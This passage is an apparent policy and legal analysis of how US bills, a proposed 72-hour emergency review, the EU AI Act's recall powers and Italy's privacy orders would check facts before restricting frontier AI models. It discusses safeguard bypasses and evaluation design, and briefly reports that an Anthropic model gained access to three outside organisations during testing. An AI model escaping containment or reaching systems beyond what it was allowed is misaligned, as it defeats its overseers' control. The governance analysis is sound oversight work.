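Even the stricter assessment covers a company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation. That is useful background in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether one reported technique works or what it could unlock, which is what Commerce needed to know in June.

The bill's legal standard would be hard for any evaluator to apply. Protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. An evaluator can measure how often a safeguard fails, but a private company with a licence has no special authority to answer political questions,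 such as whether faster drug research is worth a small chance of a deadly cyberattack.

The definition also excludes risks from information that people can find in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Under that wording, evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 would not have helped Anthropic, because GPT-5.5 is also a foundation model, but evidence that the vulnerabilities were already public might have helped.

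The July bill did little to protect the new under secretary from political pressure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, whereas the President nominates and the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. It adds that the bill never mentions CAISI. The bill's predecessor, a June draft called the Great American AI Act, would have formally established CAISI under a director chosen by the secretary, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office.

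Both versions would have overridden some state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raised the same objection to the July bill and added that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. That omission also affects fact-finding, because an employee may know about a failed test long before an auditor does.

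### Three bills in December

By early December Congress had three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who is still talking to her but has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

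| | Who tests | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block one that seems unacceptably dangerous |

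The SAFE AI Act would do the least to separate testing from decision-making. The evaluators would work for the government, and the secretary would decide based on their results. But the Act would give evaluators by far the best access, because they would test models before the developer used them, even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Such an order would depend on measurements that are still disputed.

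In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) makes a practical case for government testers. There are only about five frontier developers, so a public team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The government also has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private evaluator can match. But it lacks up-to-date methods, enough skilled people and access to the models.

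Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, disagrees in an endorsement of the July bill collected by Capitol Releases. He argues that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and wants competing verifiers who answer for "real-world outcomes". Private firms can also pay engineers more than the civil service does, and a President cannot fire their directors. Competition helps only if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator, since developers have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Congress could avoid that by paying the evaluators itself and assigning them to companies.

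The timing of the bills is also a problem. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and no one could obtain a licence until they were written. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start after 18 months. During that time, the secretary could shut down a model without the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence. Khan warns that Congress would make the same mistake if it overrode state laws before the federal tests meant to replace them exist.

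A court could apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to decisions under a new statute, unless Congress wrote in an exemption like the one in export law. But a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's makes lawsuits less useful to the developer. If an official orders a model offline, a judge can bring it back by staying the order, but staying a refusal to approve a model still leaves the developer without approval. The developer would need a court to order the release, and judges seldom order an agency to approve something the agency thinks dangerous. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, developers already face this difficulty without a statute that sets out their rights.

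### Rasser's 72-hour review

Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology and national security, published the fullest proposal for checking facts in an emergency. He wants Congress to create an independent AI security agency, with CAISI as its technical core, and to pass a separate, narrow power to issue emergency orders. He treats these as two problems because officials with an evaluator but no such power would still rely on export law, while orders issued without an evaluator would be based on whatever someone told the secretary.

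In ordinary times the agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, have a third party validate the results, and write down its findings. A credible report of an acute danger would start a faster procedure:

1. The agency spends up to 72 hours checking the report.
2. It can then issue a temporary order that limits the danger.
3. Independent evaluators validate the finding.
4. The agency issues a full written determination within 30 days.
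5. If it misses a deadline, the order lapses.

The government carries the burden of proof throughout, and the courts can review the result. Rasser also matches the remedy to the problem:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow bypass of the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
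| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other departments |

A scale like this gives officials milder options, but much depends on the tester who establishes which row applies. In the June dispute, Amazon's finding belonged in the top row by Anthropic's account, but in the third or fourth by David Sacks's, which involved a working cyber weapon.

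Rasser says the June order followed about 24 hours of frantic activity that began with Amazon's finding. Under his procedure, the agency would have answered around Sunday 14 June, and the models would have stayed online until then. A temporary order could then have lasted until mid-July, well beyond the 18 days of Lutnick's letter. The procedure would have improved the process through a narrower order and a written finding, but it would not have shortened the wait. Rasser does not specify which court would review the order or how quickly, so the order might still expire before a judge reviewed it.

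#### Is 72 hours enough?

Developers spend months probing their own models, but Rasser argues that the agency could do its review in three days because it would check one claim against baselines it already holds, rather than evaluate the model from the beginning. CAISI's agreements with five developers make this fairly plausible for those companies. It is less plausible for a developer that has never submitted a model or has changed its model since the last review.

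In three days, engineers can probably rerun a reported technique, count how often it succeeds and check whether the resulting code works. They are much less likely to discover everything else the technique might unlock, which was arguably what mattered most about Fable 5. A 72-hour finding is therefore better support for a temporary restriction on one capability than for a worldwide shutdown.

Some dangers also require action in less than three days. Congress could allow a much shorter hold, perhaps of one day, while the review begins. Officials would be tempted to use it every time, so it would need a firm time limit.

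#### Industry capture

An agency that relies on developers for access, data and future employees may come to see things as they do. Rasser replies that the existing arrangement is worse. In June, the chief executive of a competitor took a private report to a cabinet secretary, nobody independent checked it, and the government published no record. (Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes "competitor" too simple a word, but the point about process stands.)

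He proposes several protections. The agency's money would come from Congress instead of industry fees, several accredited evaluators would compete, and staff would face conflict-of-interest rules and a cooling-off period. The agency would publish unclassified findings, congressional auditors would examine its work, and its powers would expire unless Congress renewed them.

These protections deal with the agency's people and money but do less about its methods. Under a blueprint that OpenAI published in June, CAISI would develop some of its most important measurements with the companies it measures. Khan accepts that this may be the quickest way to fill the gap, but notes that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most. She thinks public notice and comment would help.

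Companies also influence the law that the agency works under. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing system that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The opinion piece *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Companies are entitled to lobby, and their engineers know things that legislators need to hear, but the two proposals are a reason to judge a developer's position by the legislation it drafts.

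#### Political control

Critics of CAISI say that its mission changes with each administration and that the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser agrees, and considers this the best argument for a statute that gives its leaders fixed, staggered terms and protects its funding.

Courts may not uphold fixed terms that protect an agency's leaders from dismissal. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, from dismissal at will. The more power an agency has to issue binding orders, the harder it is to defend such protection for its leaders. That is another reason to separate the tester from the official who gives the order. A body that only reports facts exercises much less executive power, so Congress would probably have more freedom to protect its leaders.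 The secretary would remain answerable for the order and have to explain in writing any departure from the tester's findings.

Resources are also a political matter. Rasser wants the agency to have special pay scales, staff on loan from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories, and its own classified computing. He points to existing proposals for about $100 million a year, ten times what CAISI gets now. Without comparable resources, most orders under his plan would lapse when the deadlines passed.

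### When the evaluator misses its deadline

OpenAI's blueprint would require every frontier developer to submit to a CAISI evaluation before release. But CAISI could not block the model, and if it did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. CAISI has about 30 staff, so when several developers release models in the same month, it might often fail to finish in time.

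Under such a rule, a developer gains by handing over its model late or answering questions slowly. An administration that dislikes testing can also weaken the law by leaving posts empty. Congress could deal with the first problem by starting the time limit only when the developer has provided full access. The second is harder to fix, because an office without staff cannot do its work, however the law is worded.

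The opposite rule, which bars a model's release until the evaluator finishes, protects the public from a rushed launch but lets officials quietly punish a company by delaying. They don't have to refuse approval, give reasons or compile a record. A court can compel a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but a rival would probably have released something better by then. The Pentagon's conduct towards Anthropic makes this worry plausible.

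American drug regulation offers a compromise. A company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after it sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The agency can also impose a hold later if it learns something new. Officials therefore have a reason to review the plan within 30 days, but they can still act if they miss the deadline.

That approach suits a hosted AI model, which the developer can restrict or withdraw after release, but it is a poor fit for a model with public weights. The default should therefore probably depend on whether the release can be reversed. If the evaluator is late, the developer could release a hosted model, perhaps to a limited group of users at first, but would have to keep the weights of an open-weight model private until the evaluation was complete.

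Emergency orders need a different default because the restriction is already hurting someone. Rasser would let them lapse, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the model stays offline if the Secretary does not act. Letting orders lapse gives the agency a stronger incentive to finish. But an understaffed agency could lose a justified order on day 30 because its tester was busy with another model. A single short extension, with written reasons and the evidence gathered so far, would reduce that risk. Congress would also have to stop the agency from letting an order lapse and immediately issuing an identical one on the same facts.

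### Findings a court cannot reproduce

A judge reviewing an AI order may never see the test repeated. The developer may have patched the model, or the method may be classified. A model's answers also vary, so the same request can produce attack code one time and a refusal the next.

That last point can badly mislead a court. If a bypass works in a fraction *q* of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails in all *n* attempts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A bypass that works once in a hundred tries therefore has about a 60 percent chance of failing fifty times in a row, and a developer's engineers could honestly testify that they had tried it fifty times and never seen it work. They would need about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once, and an attacker with a script can make that many in a few hours.

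A court can learn little from a bare statement that a test succeeded or that nobody could repeat it. A useful finding includes the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, the number of attempts and successes, and how the tester decided that an output was dangerous. The developer should have to preserve that version of the model, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require. A second evaluator with a security clearance could then rerun the test for the court without revealing the method to the public.

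In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste storage, the Supreme Court said judges must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise, at the frontiers of science. A department defending an AI order would cite that case, but its argument would be weaker if the secretary had no testers or had not consulted them.

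Judges can also insist that the other side see the evidence. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged an air pollution standard based partly on tests whose details the agency had disclosed too late for them to answer. The D.C. Circuit sent the standard back, objecting to rules based on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knew. The case concerned a general rule and involved no emergency or state secrets, but its reasoning also fits an order based on an undisclosed bypass.

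A trial judge can also appoint a neutral expert, but an appeals court cannot easily do so. If Congress sends AI orders straight to an appeals court, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, the independent assessment has to be in the record before the case arrives.

Two qualified evaluators may still disagree. The judge then needs to decide only whether the official considered both findings and gave a sensible reason for preferring one, not which evaluator is right. An official who fears a catastrophe can reasonably rely on the more worrying result, as long as the order is no broader than that result supports.

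## The European Union's power to restrict or recall an AI model

The European Union already has the kind of power that Lieu and Sobel wanted their legislatures to create. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can tell a company to restrict a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The power took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

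The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5, can do many kinds of task. A system is a product built on a model, such as a program that ranks job applicants. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), the Commission supervises the models, and national authorities enforce most of the rules on systems. The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and their developers have extra duties to test them and reduce that risk.

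Full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The delay matters little for frontier models, since companies have replaced nearly all of those released before August 2025.

### From an alert to a recall

A case can begin with the scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts serve two-year terms. era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported their appointment in June. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It also needs the support of at least a simple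 majority of members, or 31 of the 60, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). This threshold protects companies from alerts that only a few alarmed members support, but collecting 31 votes could take days.

The Commission can act without an alert or decline to act after receiving one. An alert still gives experts' reasons to officials who might prefer to do nothing. American law gives no testing body a comparable role.

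The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to supply and by when, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI, can test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission may also appoint outside experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to do the testing.

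The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow these testers all the access that the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers did, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and train the next version to pass them.

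The Commission chooses the experts, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a developer would choose its own auditor. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the two have had contracts with each other in at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides whether the objection is sound.

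The last step is a measure under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds. The Commission can ask a company to comply with its general duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall has no such condition, even though it covers the harshest measure. All three must be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably read that phrase strictly in a recall case, but a company could not win simply by showing that no evaluation had taken place.

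Article 93 calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, and Article 101 does not provide for daily penalties.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The promise would then be part of a legal decision, unlike Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department in June. The company would seldom challenge a decision it had negotiated. The Commission could reopen the case if the company broke its promise.

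Articles 90 to 94 do not require the Commission to publish a recall request or report it to the European Parliament. When a case starts with an alert, the AI Office must tell the board about each measure, so the national governments would know about it.

### The right to answer first

Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights that an older product-safety law, Regulation 2019/1020, gives manufacturers (Springlex, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, 2024). Article 18 of that regulation, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires the authority to state the exact grounds for its decision, send the decision to the company without delay, and explain the available remedies and their deadlines. The authority must give the company at least ten working days to respond before it decides.

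Anthropic had no such period in June. Ten working days from the Friday Lutnick's letter arrived would have ended on 26 June, the day he partly lifted the restriction.

The authority can skip the prior hearing if the matter is too urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its own decision. The regulation sets no specific deadline for that review.

The Commission also has a faster power under its procedural rules, which have been in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the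 Act. The provision contains no expiry date.

The Commission may not have had the authority to give itself this power to order interim measures. The AI Act required it to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and Articles 90 to 94 do not mention interim measures. The EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets grant such powers expressly. A company could therefore argue that the Commission created a power the Act did not give it. The Commission's best answer is *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case in which the Court of Justice found an implied power to order interim measures in a regulation that did not mention them. The Court required such measures to be temporary, go no further than the situation required and remain open to challenge. An order without an end date might not count as temporary.

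A company facing a fine has more time and sees more of the evidence. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft allowed only 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The reply must be in writing and at most 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (CMS, 2026) contrasts the draft's broad powers of access with its "tightly structured defence rights".

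The company also gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, as long as they do not share it with the company. This sensibly addresses the secrecy problem in the American cases, because someone on the company's side who understands the tests can look for mistakes. The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel.

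These rules on access to the file apply only to proceedings for a fine. A company facing only a recall would have to rely on the general right of access to one's file in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Developers therefore have stronger procedural protection against a fine than against a recall, even though a recall would harm most of them more.

### National bans on AI systems

Articles 79 and 81 set out a different procedure for most AI systems. According to Springlex (2024), it covers high-risk systems that endanger people, prohibited systems, and systems that both break the Act's transparency rules and present a risk. Suppose the French authority responsible for AI products has good reason to think that a company's program endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 79* text, the authority evaluates the program and, if it finds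 a breach, orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the program. If the company does too little, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the program in France and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

The other states and the Commission may then object. If nobody does, the law treats the ban as justified. Otherwise, the Commission consults the French authority and the company, then decides whether the ban is justified. The deadlines are shorter if the program breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions, as the European Commission's *Article 81* page also shows.

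| Stage | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Company answers before the order to correct | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | The same |
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls | At most 15 working days | The same |
| Other states or the Commission object | 3 months from notice of the ban | 30 days |
| Commission decides | 6 months from notice | 60 days |

A company that uses all its time can therefore delay a provisional ban for about five weeks after the authority first raises the breach, unless the authority invokes urgency or sets a shorter deadline. Once imposed, the ban stays in force while other governments consider it, and it is confirmed if they don't object. If the Commission upholds the ban, every other member state must impose similar restrictions, as *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* explains. If the Commission rejects it, France must withdraw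 the ban, but by then the company may have been out of the French market for six months.

An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed many well-known products from this route in July. The AI Office now has sole authority under the Act over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. These include ChatGPT and Claude's app, but not a hospital's chatbot built on someone else's model. A national authority that suspects a breach by ChatGPT can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office must notify the national authority before restricting a system on that country's market.

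The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the AI Office stronger tools against these systems than against models. The office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover, for example when the company ignores an order to correct a system. It must also publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises.

The same law postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, so for now the national route mainly concerns prohibited practices and transparency. On 2 December 2026 the prohibitions expanded to cover systems that produce child abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, if the systems lack reasonable safeguards. Not every country was ready to enforce the Act. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that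 by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their official contact point, though the deadline was August 2025. National data-protection authorities have separate powers under privacy law, and Italy's has used them against chatbots.

### Review by the EU courts

A company that wants to overturn a Commission measure sues in the General Court in Luxembourg. It has two months from notification to file, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

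The company to which the Commission addressed the measure can sue. Any member state, the European Parliament and the Council can also sue, without showing that the measure harmed them. A customer can sue only if it shows that the measure affects it directly and singles it out from everyone else, a test that dates from *Plaumann* (1963). A firm like Legion LegalTech, which built its product on Claude, would probably fail this test because thousands of other businesses are in the same position.

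The EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects. A company can be fined for ignoring an Article 93 request, so a request to recall a model should be reviewable even though it is called a request. A request for information that the company has no duty to answer probably would not be.

The court can annul a measure if the Commission lacked the power to take it, skipped an essential procedural step, broke the law or misused its powers. Misuse means acting mainly for a purpose other than the stated one, which is close to what Lin found at the Pentagon. Judges give the Commission considerable discretion on complex technical judgments. But in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion. A recall based on a single unrepeated bypass could fail this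 test, which resembles the American arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

The court has what EU law calls unlimited jurisdiction over fines, which means it can substitute its own judgment and cancel, reduce or increase them. But it can only uphold or annul a recall, in whole or in part, so it could not replace a worldwide withdrawal of a feature with a milder safeguard of its own design. A company can also sue the EU for damages, but it has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and an honest mistake made under pressure would often not qualify.

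A lawsuit does not suspend the measure. The company must ask the president of the General Court for interim relief and show that it has an arguable case, that it risks serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and that the balance of interests favours it. Judges usually treat lost revenue as reparable, unless the loss threatens the company's survival or would permanently damage its market position. In extreme cases, the president can grant temporary relief before the Commission has replied.

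Amazon's dispute over the EU's online platform law shows how the EU courts review a Commission decision. In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's store a "very large online platform", which required it, among other things, to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements. Amazon sued in July. In late September the president of the General Court suspended the archive requirement, a rare success for a company. The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice cancelled the suspension. He accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but he gave more weight to the public interest in having the law take effect. The General Court dismissed Amazon's lawsuit in November 2025, 28 months after it began.

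A developer could expect even more difficulty getting a recall suspended, because a judge who would not suspend a rule about advertisements is unlikely to restore a model that the Commission calls dangerous. The main judgment can come faster than it did in Amazon's case. When TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged its designation under the digital markets law, the General Court used an expedited procedure and ruled against the company in eight months. But if a challenge to a recall took as long as Amazon's case, the model would be several generations out of date by the time it returned to Europe.

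### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission has used the mildest of its powers, the request for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that more than thirty companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

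On 11 September, asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Press accounts up to early December describe only requests for information, with no restriction or recall.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's break-ins after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Its requests cover the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations.

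Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and both companies were running tests. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. The Commission could argue that once a model is on sale, its developer must manage the risk throughout the model's life, and that an escape during testing is evidence about the version people can buy. That argument would be weaker for a model the developer had never released.

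### Two complaints about the Commission

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The ordinary sequence of request, evaluation and hearing is too slow for an attack that lasts a weekend. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The July amendments provide for the Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget.

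The interim power removes most of the legal delay, if the courts accept it. The Commission could immediately order a company to keep a model off the European market and hear its objections afterwards. The Commission would need signs of a breach, but a developer that leaves a serious flaw unfixed has probably broken its duty to reduce systemic risk. The bigger obstacle is that officials must first know about the danger and understand it. A European order would also do little about an attack launched from computers outside the EU, because it applies only to the EU market.

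The opposite complaint is that the Commission decides the cases it investigates. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the Office has no separate legal existence. One institution therefore opens the case, picks the experts, decides whether the case is urgent, considers the company's answer and sets the fine. Companies have made this objection to the Commission's competition cases for decades. Those cases at least have a hearing officer from outside the investigating department, and companies can ask for an oral hearing, but the AI rules provide for neither.

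The usual defence of letting one authority both investigate and punish is that a court can correct its decisions later. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this arrangement for an Italian competition authority because judges could fully review its decisions. That reasoning works well for fines under the AI Act, but less well for a recall, which the EU courts can review only for legality and will seldom suspend. The Commission could answer that a recall needs fewer safeguards than a penalty because its purpose is to protect the public, not to punish. That is a fair answer for an order lasting a week, but less so for one that keeps a product off the market for two years until a court rules.

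In an emergency, the second complaint is probably stronger. The law already lets the Commission act at once, but consulting the panel and the outside experts is optional, and an official in a hurry will be tempted to skip it. The EU could require a few panel members to examine the evidence within a week of any interim order, and let the order lapse unless the Commission renewed it after reading their opinion. The order would stay in force during that week, so the review would not delay the response to a real danger.

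## Italy's emergency orders against ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek

Italy began using privacy law to stop chatbots more than three years before the Commission gained its power over AI models. The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), halted Replika in February 2023, ChatGPT in March 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025. Parliament elects the Garante's four members for a single seven-year term, so they do not answer to a minister.

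### How one official can stop a service

Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so a ban on processing Italian users' data amounts to a ban on the service in Italy.

The four members normally decide together. If a case is too urgent to convene them, an internal rule lets the president act alone, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the Replika order. The board must then ratify the measure at its first suitable meeting, within thirty days, or it loses effect from the day the president adopted it. This default favours the company, unlike the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but the president and his three colleagues decide whether to ratify the order. Once ratified, the order has no end date.

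A company based abroad has sixty days to challenge the order in an ordinary court, where a single judge decides. The only further appeal is to Italy's highest court, on points of law, as in a case that went there directly from a Milan trial court (Corte di cassazione, 2026). Suing does not lift a ban, but the judge can stay it, even before a hearing if serious and irreparable harm is imminent.

### ChatGPT goes offline for four weeks

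On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, cites media coverage and a check by the authority. Stanzione found that OpenAI gave no privacy information to users or to the people whose data it had collected, had no suitable legal basis for training on personal data, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages. The ban took effect when OpenAI received the order, and disobeying it would have been a crime. OpenAI then had twenty days to reply.

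Some of these findings needed no technical assessment, because anyone could see that a notice was missing or open an account without being asked their age. The legal basis for training was more debatable, and OpenAI might have been able to defend its position if the Garante had asked.

Critics attacked the order's reasoning at once. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called the order thinly reasoned and rushed. Carlo Blengino, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quotes, objected that Stanzione had acted alone without explaining why the case was so urgent. The order also omits the event that prompted the investigation, a bug that on 20 March had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and may have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. OpenAI had since fixed the bug, so it was a weak reason for a ban ten days later. The board met OpenAI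 by video on 5 April, and it is hard to see why its four members could not also have met by video on 30 March.

OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The video meeting gave OpenAI a hearing within a week of the order and three days before the full board ratified it on 8 April.

On 11 April the board set nine conditions, listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April to get the ban suspended:

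- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data;
- let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from others;
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible;
- show users the notice before they registered;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
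- let users object to training on their own data, if it chose legitimate interest;
- add an age gate.

The last two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and a publicity campaign, were due in May. The fifth condition let OpenAI resolve Stanzione's finding on legal basis, at least for the time being, by choosing a different basis, which suggests that the finding was less serious than it sounded.

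OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven requirements, and ChatGPT returned that day (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023). The Garante had asked for an age gate that kept out minors based on their stated age, but it accepted a slightly weaker one that let in teenagers aged 13 to 17 who confirmed that a parent had agreed.

### A €15 million fine and a judgment about jurisdiction

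OpenAI then placed an interview and advertisements in Italian newspapers for the publicity campaign, and the Garante objected that it had not approved them. This dispute became one of the grounds for a €15 million fine, which the Garante imposed in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) and announced that December. The other grounds were the unreported data breach, the missing legal basis, poor transparency and the lack of age checks. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign across radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

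OpenAI sued, and on 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision. She based her judgment solely on which country's authority was entitled to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in one EU country normally deals with that country's authority in cross-border cases. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally opened its case. Colla held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland. She relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EU's data-protection authorities agreed that a pending case transfers to the country of the company's new main office if no authority has yet made a final decision.

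The Garante had sent Ireland only the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. Colla found no legal basis for that distinction, and thought it would force a court to decide what kind of breach had occurred before knowing which authority was competent.

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) criticises Colla's reasoning because she never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an office there. If Ireland cannot, a company could end the case against it by opening an office there during the investigation. This is a serious gap, but Colla's rule is clear and easy to apply, and the essay's alternative would leave several authorities pursuing one company for the same launch.

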